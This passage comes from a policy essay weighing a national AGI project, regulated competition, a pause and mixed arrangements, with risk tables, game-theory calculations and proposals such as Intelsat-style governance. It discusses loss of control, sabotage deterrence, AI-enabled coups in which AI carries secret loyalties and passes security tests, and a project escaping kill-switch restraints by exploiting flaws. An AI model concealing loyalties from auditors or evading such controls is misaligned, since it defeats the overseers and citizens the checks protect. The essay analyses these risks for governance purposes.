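The first risk is war. A rival that shares the two assumptions will see an American project as a threat to its existence. Before the project is finished, it might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons against data centres or chip factories, hoping that the conflict would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three circumstances that might avert such an attack and find none of them satisfactory. The rival might not know what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but it would need enormous data centres and supply chains, which would be hard to hide. Or the rival might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side would have time to spare for safety.

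If spies can get into the project, a rival state can keep pace by stealing its work. Keeping them out would give the rival more reason to attack, and gathering the work in a few well-guarded places would make it easier to destroy in one strike.

If the project survives, its leaders may lose control of the AI they have built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely this is, but they argue that assuming the AI would give a decisive military advantage makes losing control both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every army would be very hard to stop. It would be decisive only if it improved too quickly for rivals to copy, which would leave researchers little time to develop new methods of control.

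The last danger is to democracy. The few people who controlled such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup easier. A hurried, secret project would also give the public no say in the system's design.

Even if a country had an 80% chance of avoiding the danger at each of the three stages, its chance of avoiding all three would be only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

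Katzke and Futerman conclude that states should prefer mutual restraint. They score each country's outcome at 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those scores, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, and it has the same structure as the earlier example of a state that fears the technology.

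This hopeful conclusion is the weakest step because it assumes that victory is worth little more than a race. A government that trusted its own safety work might score victory at 12, and would then want to race even if its rival stopped. In Katzke and Futerman's own example of how this can happen, a government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that there is a 20% chance China will build it if America doesn't, so it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building it below 10%, or below 1% if the government put its own risk at 1%.

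They also expect that inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its size, though they concede that distributed training or better algorithms could change this. They rely partly on research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain when arms control works. In their own essay for the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so hard to separate.

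It is also uncertain whether an alarmed rival would attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* doubts that China or the United States would go to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the programme. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962. A rival would have more reason to take such a risk if it saw an AI system rapidly improving itself.

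James Fearon, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that even AGI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike, because nobody could test such an attack realistically beforehand and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect its systems from outside networks. If he is right, a rival has less to fear from an American project, and the United States has less to gain from winning. But Karl Mueller warns in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a fear of being disarmed could start a war just as easily if it were mistaken.

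Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to people who accept its assumptions. They agree that if AI's military value grows gradually, rivals can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. Someone who wants a project for ordinary military reasons, or to protect model weights, can reject their first assumption without contradiction. Aschenbrenner can't, because he expects anyone with superintelligence to dominate those without it. The argument is strong against his version of the project, because his case requires rivals to be alarmed enough to race but not enough to attack.

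### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think states could use the threat of attack to prevent a race. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), calling it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. In their view, a superpower would threaten to sabotage the rival's project before that happened, and since each side could do this, neither would try to build superintelligence alone.

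The threatened attacks would escalate from covert sabotage, such as interference with a training run, to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the targeted state a chance to back down. Fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems develop their successors without human help, could be one line that a project must not cross. Hendrycks expects that stage to last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it.

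MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence:

| Condition | MIRI's assessment |
|---|---|
| A state cannot take the dangerous step without crossing the line | Doubtful, because it can approach in small steps and then move very fast |
| The rival can see when a state crosses it | Doubtful, because even developers cannot predict a model's abilities |
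| Both sides know where the line is | Not yet, because the proposal does not define it precisely |
| The rival is able to carry out the threat | Partly, because sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| The rival is willing to carry it out | Uncertain for open attacks, though a ladder of smaller steps may help |
| The threatened cost exceeds the gain | Doubtful if the cost is delay and the gain is world dominance |
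| The threatened state weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

MIRI considers the line itself the main problem. Inspections would help a rival see how far a project had got, and Hendrycks and his colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept them. But that threat is not credible if the rival needs the inspections to detect a breach. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that progress is harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

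The limited evidence on sabotage suggests that it would delay a project rather than stop it. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can also restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. In war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued, but more slowly.

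Slower progress on both sides could still be useful. In the earlier example, with China working 1.25 times as fast, suppose sabotage slows both countries by a fifth. The project then reaches AGI in 25 months instead of 20, and China in 33 instead of 26.4. This gives the world five more months to prepare before anyone reaches AGI, and the project's lead grows from 6.4 months to eight. However, it also means a continuing secret conflict between two nuclear powers, in which either may misjudge how far the other will go.

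Good security could make that conflict more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became highly resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only remaining threat to them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain that deterrence by sabotage needs security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states observe the project and interfere with it. A project with the isolated cluster and strict vetting that its supporters recommend might be too secure for this kind of deterrence to work.

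In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford finds it unclear whether the proposal predicts what states will do or recommends what they should do. Hidden progress, vague limits and attacks that are hard to trace are good reasons not to rely on sabotage as a policy, but a frightened state might still try it. A government planning a project would therefore have to prepare for sabotage even if it thought deterrence wouldn't work.

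Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, rate how much risk each path carries. They use "lock-in" to mean harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a worldwide dictatorship.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing US project | High | Low | High | High |
| Competition with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
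| Preparation for a halt, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

On these ratings, a racing project improves on competition only in preventing misuse, and increases the risks of war and lock-in. The ratings are the judgements of two researchers whose organisation favours a halt, and they do not cover a cautious project. MIRI would also keep a role for deterrence but set the threshold much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could detect a breach of that threshold more easily, but some benefits of advanced AI would be lost, as under a pause.

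### Can speed make rivals safer?

In the 2025 collection, Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be more stable. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period before AGI when states know that something powerful is coming but cannot judge each other's progress. They may assume the worst and act on it, as the United States and the Soviet Union nearly did in several crises between 1945 and 1962. Faster development would shorten this period. Once AGI existed, governments could also use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid misreading each other.

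Her argument depends on openness as well as speed, because she assumes that governments can follow their rivals' progress through published test results, the scale of training and similar signs. A secret project would be fast but not open. She also assumes that AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period of uncertainty that speed could shorten. If AGI is two or three years away, as in the lead calculation, there is much less to gain from speed.

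Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry take less care over safety and security. His objection and her argument could both be right, because a faster race might make a war caused by misunderstanding less likely but an accident more likely.

A project could give rivals some of the information Kreps wants without handing over its weights. It could publish how much compute it uses, how its models score on tests of dangerous abilities and the point at which it has promised to stop. Mueller lists such reassurance as one way to avert an attack, alongside stronger defences and threats of retaliation. These methods can conflict, since a project that hides its data centres to protect them from missiles also hides them from the rivals it wants to reassure. Openness also carries a risk, because reports that reassure a rival while the project is years from AGI could alarm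 it once they show that AGI is close.

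## How is power distributed under each regime?

A government project that reassured foreign rivals could still threaten the freedom of people at home. This danger is the main reason Forethought tentatively opposes centralisation. Forethought also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates. Someone who thinks that risk is much higher might accept more concentration of power to reduce it.

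### How a merger concentrates power

According to Forethought, merging developers removes the rivals best placed to expose abuse, reduces outside access to advanced AI and ties the developer more closely to the executive. The president has limited time and attention, so five companies would each work less closely with the White House than a single project would. The project could also draw on the state's money and legal powers, and the developer and the government would be less able to restrain each other.

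All three effects could make a coup easier. A coup normally needs many people to help, or at least to stand aside, but soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd and officials may leak the plan. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces.

Advanced AI could remove that obstacle. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this might happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The people who build AI could give it a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to develop weapons, hack computers and plan strategy until nobody could stop them.

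A single project would make secret loyalties harder to find. Suppose that each expert team that examines a model has a 30% chance of discovering one. The chance that at least one of four independent teams at rival companies would discover it is 76%, compared with 30% for the project's own auditors alone. The real difference may be smaller, since rivals can usually examine only the released product and may all use methods with the same blind spot. Insiders at a single project could also keep exclusive access to its best system for longer, because no competitor would be selling anything similar.

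The number of developers makes less difference to a leader who wants obedient AI soldiers. A president needs only one willing supplier, and if there are five companies, he can ask each of them. Competition helps more if the state buys its critical systems from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend, because a plotter would then have to corrupt several kinds of AI at once. A single project would rule out this safeguard, since the state would have only one supplier.

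These arguments concern AI that does not yet exist. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power does not by itself prove that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone who predicts one must also explain why the usual corrections would fail. Davidson and colleagues give a plausible explanation of why those corrections might not prevent a coup. Courts and elections restrain a leader only if enough people carry out their decisions, and AI might replace those people.

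### Could checks hold?

Forethought suggests several ways to limit a project's power, and Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for secret loyalties. Each has a weak point:

| Check | What it would do | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Limited role | The project trains and tests models, and private companies adapt and sell them | The project could hold back its newest model |
| Limits on spending | The project may not buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby | It would still influence the officials it works with every day |
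| Openness | The project publishes its models' abilities and its analysis of the risks | Outsiders may be unable to confirm the reports |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Experts search each model for hidden allegiances | Few experts would be independent of the project |

The government could drop any of these checks. Forethought has seen no plan that comes close to showing what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

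The project's leaders could get into that position without planning a coup. They might suspend outside access for a month during a crisis with China, extend the suspension when the crisis continued, and find after a year that nobody outside the project understood its newest system well enough to object.

Checks are more likely to last if other people hold the means of enforcing them before the project becomes powerful. For example, if several companies already have the weights of the project's second-best model, the project cannot easily take them back. Bostrom suggests a stricter mechanism to protect foreign investors' stakes in an AI company from seizure by the American government. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the company's data centres, which would stop working if too few messages arrived.

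Congress, the courts and state governments could hold the keys to a national project in the same way. But this would restrain the project only while it depended on those data centres. It could escape the restraint if it could quickly build new ones or find a flaw in the locks.

### Ownership and control

Public ownership of an AI project can be very unequal worldwide, though it may seem fairer than private ownership because a government is supposed to represent all its citizens. Bostrom illustrates this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone owns the same amount, to 1, when one person owns everything. He imagines a project that all Americans own equally and in which nobody else has a share. If a fraction f of the world's people own something equally and the rest own none of it, the coefficient is 1 − f. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population,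 so the coefficient is about 0.96.

Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. He starts from 0.89 for all wealth and raises it slightly because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth in general. If people around the world owned AI companies in the same proportions as they own other shares, ownership would therefore be slightly more equal than under the American project. Bostrom adds that taxes on the companies' profits would spread the gains further.

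In June 2025, when Bostrom was writing, the public could not buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI on the stock market, and a few people held the controlling stakes in Alphabet and Meta. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence even if anyone could buy shares, but he thinks they would probably have less under a project that belonged to one country.

The comparison is also of little use for judging who has control. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and others carry one. If the 1,000-vote shares made up 1% of the total, someone who owned all of them would have 91% of the votes. Even where all shares carry equal votes, fund managers cast many of those votes on behalf of savers. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500. People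 seldom choose a pension fund for the way it votes, which weakens Bostrom's comparison of such firms to elected representatives.

Control of a national project could differ just as much from its ownership. The figure of 0.96 assumes that every American has equal influence, which Bostrom calls optimistic. If the president alone decided what the project did, the coefficient for control would be almost exactly 1.

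That is a rise of only 0.04, about the same as the difference between world share ownership and a project owned by all Americans. Yet most people would think the change from democracy to one-man rule far more serious. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) instead counts the number of people represented. Replacing a single ruler with 100 million represented citizens multiplies that number by 100 million, while then including the rest of the world multiplies it by only about 80. By this measure, keeping a project democratic is much more important than opening it to more countries. People in the excluded countries might disagree, since they would have no vote either way.

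### Power among competing companies

Open competition can also concentrate power, since few companies can afford frontier training. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant imagines the three largest AI companies gaining power from the data they hold and selling that data to a government, which uses it for surveillance. Competition between the companies would not protect the people under surveillance.

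One company might also leave the rest far behind by automating its research. Suppose two companies are three months apart when AI makes the leader's research ten times as fast. By the time the follower reaches the same point, the leader has done 30 months' worth of work at the old speed. The follower is still three months behind, but its systems may now be far less capable than the leader's. The gap would be smaller if the leader's AI researchers had to wait for experiments to run on scarce chips.

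*AGI and World Government* considers what could follow if the jump were very large. The first developer of AGI might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. It would then in effect be a world government, and its board would by default decide whom the AI obeyed. A private company is less likely than a government project to reach this position, because its government can monitor it and take it over. But if a company did succeed, its governance rules would not have been designed for political power. The chief executive might outwit or ignore the board and rule alone.

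For this scenario, Forethought thinks a government-led project would be preferable to a private one, especially if several democracies ran it together, but it does not claim that such a project would be best overall. Both this view and its earlier note, which favoured several Western developers over one, come from a fear of dictatorship. If several developers can stay close in capability, keeping them separate preserves some checks on each. If one will pull far ahead regardless, it matters more whether that developer answers to voters or to shareholders.

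Regulation could help keep developers close in capability. Forethought suggests requiring the leading developer to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so a tenfold gap equals about 11 months of progress. If automated research raised effective compute tenfold every month, the rule would cover models only a month old. A rule that let the leader keep its models to itself for 11 months would then allow a far larger gap in capability.

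Sharing models more widely also spreads dangerous capabilities. Suppose one person in ten million would attempt a mass killing if AI could help. A model with 100 million users would then have about ten such users, while one available to a few thousand vetted specialists would probably have none. A company that runs its own model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Once it publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

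Wide access helps defenders too. Software companies can use a capable model to find and fix the flaws that attackers would exploit, and many customers can install a patch within days. A new biological virus is harder to defend against, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. The case for restricting a capability is therefore stronger when attack is easier than defence.

Pluralism is possible without giving everyone every capability. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could use models as strong as the president's for legal analysis or for checking official claims, while only a few people had access to capabilities that would help design a virus. But someone would have to decide who received what, and a government could use that authority to favour its allies.

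Power can also be so dispersed that nobody is responsible for its use. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AGI may first emerge from a network of AI agents, none of which is an AGI by itself. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might collect company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them. If agents from many organisations worked together and caused harm, investigators might struggle to establish which organisation was to blame. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets, separated from the open internet and real financial systems, in which agents could trade services under audits and oversight. Someone would have to set the rules of such a market, so even a dispersed system would have a central authority.

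### Competition that removes people

Even if power stays divided among many companies, most people may lose their share of it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy and the state serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending, which depends heavily on wages, makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced to. If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people wanted.

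This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that requires a manager to approve every important decision may lose business to a rival that lets AI decide in seconds. It would then have to give its own AI more authority or keep shrinking. Governments put similar pressure on each other, particularly in military matters. Schools and employers may also invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make it harder to keep people in those jobs.

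Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to the one in states that depend on oil revenue. These governments rely less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, so they have less need to give ordinary people a say. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive such a change. But Norway still needed people to run its economy and staff its police, and a heavily automated state might not.

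In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their influence shrinks, so many may not notice or object. In the worse version, people eventually can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them for revenue. They recommend tracking the shift from people to AI, for instance by measuring AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major corporate decisions it makes. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop this shift.

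*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters because the argument depends on AI that can replace people almost everywhere. If AI remained unreliable at some essential work, the people who did that work would keep their bargaining power. Voters could also require human judges, officers or company directors while they still had the power to insist on them, though their country would then be at some disadvantage against countries without such rules.

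A single project would weaken the commercial pressure at home, and its government could choose to automate more slowly, but pressure from foreign states would remain. A government that earned its income from its own AI would also resemble an oil state more closely than a government that taxed competing companies would, because it would not even need the cooperation of the companies' owners.

### Who holds power during a pause

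A pause would interrupt the AI development that these scenarios assume will continue, although companies could still replace staff with existing models. It would also delay the systems that could make a coup easy. But the people enforcing it would need wide powers, like those the MIRI draft treaty would create over data centres, chips and research.

A government could abuse the powers it uses to enforce a pause. It might, for instance, seize a critic's servers by claiming that they were running a banned model. But the enforcers of a pause would have less power than the head of a successful AGI project, because they could stop other people from developing advanced AI but would not have a superior system of their own. An exemption for military research would remove that protection, since the state could then develop AI that it forbade everyone else to build.

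A pause could also protect the companies and countries already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, the leading companies could keep offering models that newcomers were no longer allowed to match, unless governments made them share. The United States and China could each block rulings on violations, while most other countries would have to accept inspections under rules that those two had largely written.

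One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that poorer countries are already very vulnerable because AI resources are concentrated in richer ones, which can use AI to make decisions and react much faster. A pause would stop richer countries from extending that advantage with more capable models, but it could prevent poorer countries from catching up.

Forethought calculates that if every country had an equal vote in a jointly run AGI project, people in each of about 100 smaller countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as Americans. The United States would be unlikely to accept that in a joint project or a pause. If votes were proportional to population, a country could gain votes by using AI to create large numbers of digital citizens. Forethought prefers fixed, weighted votes under an agreement that the members must renegotiate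 after a set number of years. For a pause, an expiry date would limit how long the enforcers kept their powers, but every developer would also know when to be ready to race again.

A pause would give the public and legislatures more time. Bostrom observes that governments need time to draft and vet regulations, and that if AI advances very quickly, whoever happens to hold the key positions will make many of the decisions. The outcome would then depend heavily on those people's values and competence. A two-year pause would include at least one congressional election and give lawmakers a chance to correct mistakes such as the narrow definitions in the AI Kill Switch Act.

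Those two years would be less useful to people who cannot vote their leaders out. Even in a democracy, the richest companies could spend that time lobbying for rules that kept them ahead.

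## Which circumstances favour each regime, and can they be combined?

The choice of regime depends heavily on how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to replace skilled workers. A 2024 analysis, which Barnett and Scher list among the work closest to their own, ranks three strategies under different assumptions about both. "Cooperative development" is regulated competition in which several developers work under national and international rules that favour the trustworthy ones. Under "strategic advantage", the United States or a group of allies takes over its developers, openly or in effect, and races ahead. A "global moratorium" is a coordinated pause. The columns below show the time until AI can fully replace a remote worker on any economic or scientific task.

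| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Government-led project | Regulated competition | Regulated competition |
| Moderately hard | Project or pause | Regulated competition with elaborate safeguards, or a project | Regulated competition |
| Very hard | Pause | Pause | Regulated competition |

If advanced AI is more than 20 years away, laws can mature and researchers may solve even a very hard alignment problem. If alignment is easy but time is short, the main dangers are misuse and hostile states, which one dominant project might contain. If alignment is very hard, nobody could control the system, whoever builds it. The analysis also leans towards a pause if AI will arrive within about three years, even when alignment is fairly easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse.

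These rankings assume that all three strategies are achievable and equally attractive to begin with. According to the analysis, regulated competition is the easiest to bring about, a pause is the hardest, and a project carries the most dangers of its own. The table therefore shows which way each fact should push a decision. Someone who expects a racing project to start a war could still reject it, even in the circumstances described by the top left-hand cell. The rankings leave out competition without binding limits, which is close to what exists now.

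People disagree about which of these circumstances hold today. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 expert workshop where some participants thought automated research could suddenly produce extremely dangerous systems, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

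### Why the verdicts differ

MIRI's researchers place the world in the bottom left-hand cell, and Barnett and Scher consider every path unacceptably dangerous except preparing for a halt and then halting. Forethought tentatively prefers several Western developers to one. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, ranks a slowdown agreed with China first, a push led by the US government second and a race led by companies last.

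An example with invented figures shows how estimates of the risks of misalignment, tyranny and war lead to these different verdicts. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of losing control of AI by a fifth, because its teams would race each other less, but would add four percentage points to the combined risk of tyranny and war. The project would then be safer than competition only if the risk of losing control under competition was above 20%. Someone who puts that risk at 8% would expect the project to reduce it by 1.6 points, which is less than the four points added, while someone who puts it at 80% would expect a reduction of 16 points.

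Forethought puts the risk from misalignment below 10% and accepts that a much higher estimate could reverse its conclusion. MIRI's estimate is far higher, but it also rejects a racing project because it expects one to be about as likely to lose control as competing companies. If the risk were 80% and the project removed only a fiftieth of it, the project would remove 1.6 percentage points of risk while still adding four. A high risk of misalignment therefore favours centralising only if the project would be much more careful than the companies it replaced.

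The same fear is a stronger argument for a pause. A pause that halved the risk of losing control would lower it by 40 percentage points for someone who put it at 80%, but by only four for someone who put it at 8%. The second person might reasonably decide that the lost benefits and the powers given to enforcers outweighed that reduction.

Marsh and MIRI disagree about the risk of war. Barnett and Scher rate that risk higher under a government project that races than under open competition. Marsh thinks it may be no lower when companies lead the race, because China could be just as alarmed by them. If so, leaving companies in charge does little to prevent war, and a government could at least make them spend some of their lead on safety. Marsh still much prefers an agreement. The post is loosely worded, but it seems to mean that an agreement would at least halve the risk of an existential catastrophe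 compared with a race led by the US government.

According to *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, MIRI's Barnett and Scher favour a halt because it requires the fewest things to go right and could succeed in several ways. They list seven challenges for an American project, including keeping its lead, avoiding war, keeping control of the AI and preventing a power grab at home. If the project had an independent 90% chance of meeting each challenge, it would have a 48% chance of meeting all seven.

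Counting a plan's conditions can mislead, because a single very hard one can make the plan fail. If governments had only a 10% chance of agreeing to a halt, it would hardly matter that a halt had few other conditions. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt is difficult to bring about, but they mainly assess how dangerous each path would be if the world took it. Someone deciding where to direct political effort also has to consider how likely the world is to take each path.

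Forethought thinks the quality of a regime matters more than its type. A single project might give unchecked power to a few people close to the government, or it might have to answer to outsiders and sell its models widely. Regulation of competing companies could prevent dangerous outcomes, or it could waste their safety staff's time. Both regimes need a competent government to work well, and a government that could not regulate five companies well would probably not run one project well either. A fair comparison should therefore assume the same level of government competence for both.

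### Mixed arrangements

Several proposals combine parts of the three regimes.

| Arrangement | Who builds | Who can stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | One or more companies with shareholders around the world | The host government or the company's board |
| Limited training project | One project trains the basic models, and companies adapt them | The project, for new basic models |
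| Approval of large steps | Several companies | A central body |
| CERN model | A laboratory run by several governments | The member governments |
| Intelsat model | Companies under contract to a group of states | The members, mostly by weighted vote |

Under Bostrom's proposal, open global investment, people and governments anywhere could buy shares in AGI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government, probably the United States, would promise not to nationalise the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. It could still block unsafe products or halt development of more advanced models until they met its standards. Bostrom thinks the present system roughly resembles this arrangement. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

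The shares are meant partly to calm rival states, but they do not end the race on their own, because a state can own shares and race at the same time. Suppose that winning a race to AGI is worth 100 to China, that China has a one-in-four chance of winning, and that it owns a 20% stake in the American company, worth 20 if that company wins. China can then expect 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 20 = 40 if it races, and 20 if it drops out.

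The shares could make a difference if the race were very dangerous. If racing had more than a 50% chance of a disaster that wiped out all these gains, and dropping out removed the danger, China would do better to drop out and keep its 20. Without the shares, China would gain nothing by dropping out, so it would not have this reason to stop. Bostrom likewise doubts that investment would persuade rivals to abandon their projects today, but thinks it might if the danger became extreme and obvious.

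The weakness of this arrangement is that it requires a government that can stop the company but can't seize it. To protect investors, Bostrom suggests placing data centres and model weights abroad, but this would also make it harder for the host government to enforce a shutdown. He wants influential people to own shares so that they will oppose confiscation, but they would also lose money in a long pause and might oppose that just as hard.

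Forethought's limited project would carry out only safety tests and pre-training, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with the companies that sell them. This would end the domestic race to pre-train the largest model and preserve some price competition.

But models also gain abilities after pre-training. Much of the work that OpenAI halted in 2026 was reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Companies that kept this work could race each other on it, and the project would have no power to stop them, but if the project took it over, the companies would have little left to compete on. A limit on further training, like the one in MIRI's draft treaty, could separate small adaptations from large ones, but inspectors would then have to watch the companies as well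 as the project.

Forethought also suggests keeping the developers separate but requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. How much this would slow the race depends on the order in which the body grants approval. Companies would hurry to apply if the first applicant could go ahead alone, but would gain little from being early if the body let all qualified developers start each step on the same day.

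The system would also have to cope with faster progress. Suppose each tenfold increase in effective compute needs approval and each review takes three months. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, developers would be ready for a new step about every 11 months. If automated research cut this to one month, they would spend three months out of every four waiting for approval. The approval body would then in effect be running a pause, with no agreement to restrain foreign developers, and it would face heavy pressure to shorten its reviews.

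An international project would include some of those foreign developers. One possible model is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory run by several governments. Bostrom thinks an AGI project of this kind could be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers than an American one. He also expects it to be slow to set up, to need enormous public budgets and to be hard to protect from spies, since its staff would come from many countries. The project would not prevent others from building AGI unless its members also banned rival projects.

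The other model is Intelsat, a group of states that built a worldwide satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* adapts it in detail. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries essential to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The other founders could offer the United States priority access to scarce chips, and threaten to withhold chipmaking machines if it built AGI alone.

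The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would follow shares, so the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The United States would be almost 15 percentage points short of two-thirds of the votes, so it would need the support of nearly all the other founders or of some later members.

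The draft does not list halting training as a major decision. The members would agree on a safety policy by a two-thirds vote, but the United States could decide alone to continue training in cases the policy did not cover. As a cruder protection for the other founders, half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept those switches, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips.

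Member states would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, the higher and more easily policed of the two caps compared earlier. China could join but would not be a founder. It might instead build its own system, as the Soviet Union did when it created Intersputnik in response to Intelsat. The project would then face the same foreign race as a national one. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

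### Competing now and pausing later

A country can also start with one regime and switch to another, if the other is still available when needed. The 2024 analysis finds that competition leaves the most options open. A government can tighten the rules on competing developers until they amount to a pause, or it can merge the developers. A country that has raced for dominance would find it much harder to return to cooperation, because the race would have damaged its relations with rivals. A pause could give way to regulated competition, but this would risk a compute overhang.

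The simplest sequence is to compete now and pause when AI reaches a set capability. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposes making the trigger AI that can significantly speed up AI progress. Developers would start testing for early warning signs immediately. A developer that saw them would pause unless it already had certain protections in place.

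This approach lets people postpone part of their disagreement. Someone who thinks AI will never reach the threshold gives up little by accepting it, and the Institute for Progress hopes that precise thresholds will make such compromises possible. But experts would first have to agree on what to measure. The institute cites a METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It also reports that Anthropic's tests of its Mythos models suggest progress has sped up, whereas Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up by August 2026. A threshold based on the share of research tasks AI can do might therefore trigger a pause years before a threshold based on the speed of progress would.

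Once the threshold is crossed, the Institute for Progress would have developers shift resources from the riskiest research into safety, society's defences or wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today. Developers would have more reason to comply than under a full pause, because they could earn money from the chips they reassigned to serving customers.

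Checking that they had moved the chips would be difficult. An AI agent doing research is an existing model at work, and from the outside it may look much like a model answering customers. A company could report that a data centre was serving customers while thousands of agents inside it designed the next model.

Fist and colleagues warn that their form of pacing will be impossible without preparation now. The institute's 23 recommendations include building a data centre whose activity outsiders can fully verify and giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. If AI research is fully automated in 2028, the trigger could come within about two years, and tamper-resistant chips would be ready by then only at the fast end of the estimate given earlier.

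Developers would also have to obey the trigger even though ignoring it might give them a decisive lead. Four of the leading companies have already weakened or dropped pledges of this kind. The later pause is therefore more likely if a law sets the threshold and the penalties before anyone knows which company will reach the threshold first.

### Plans A to D

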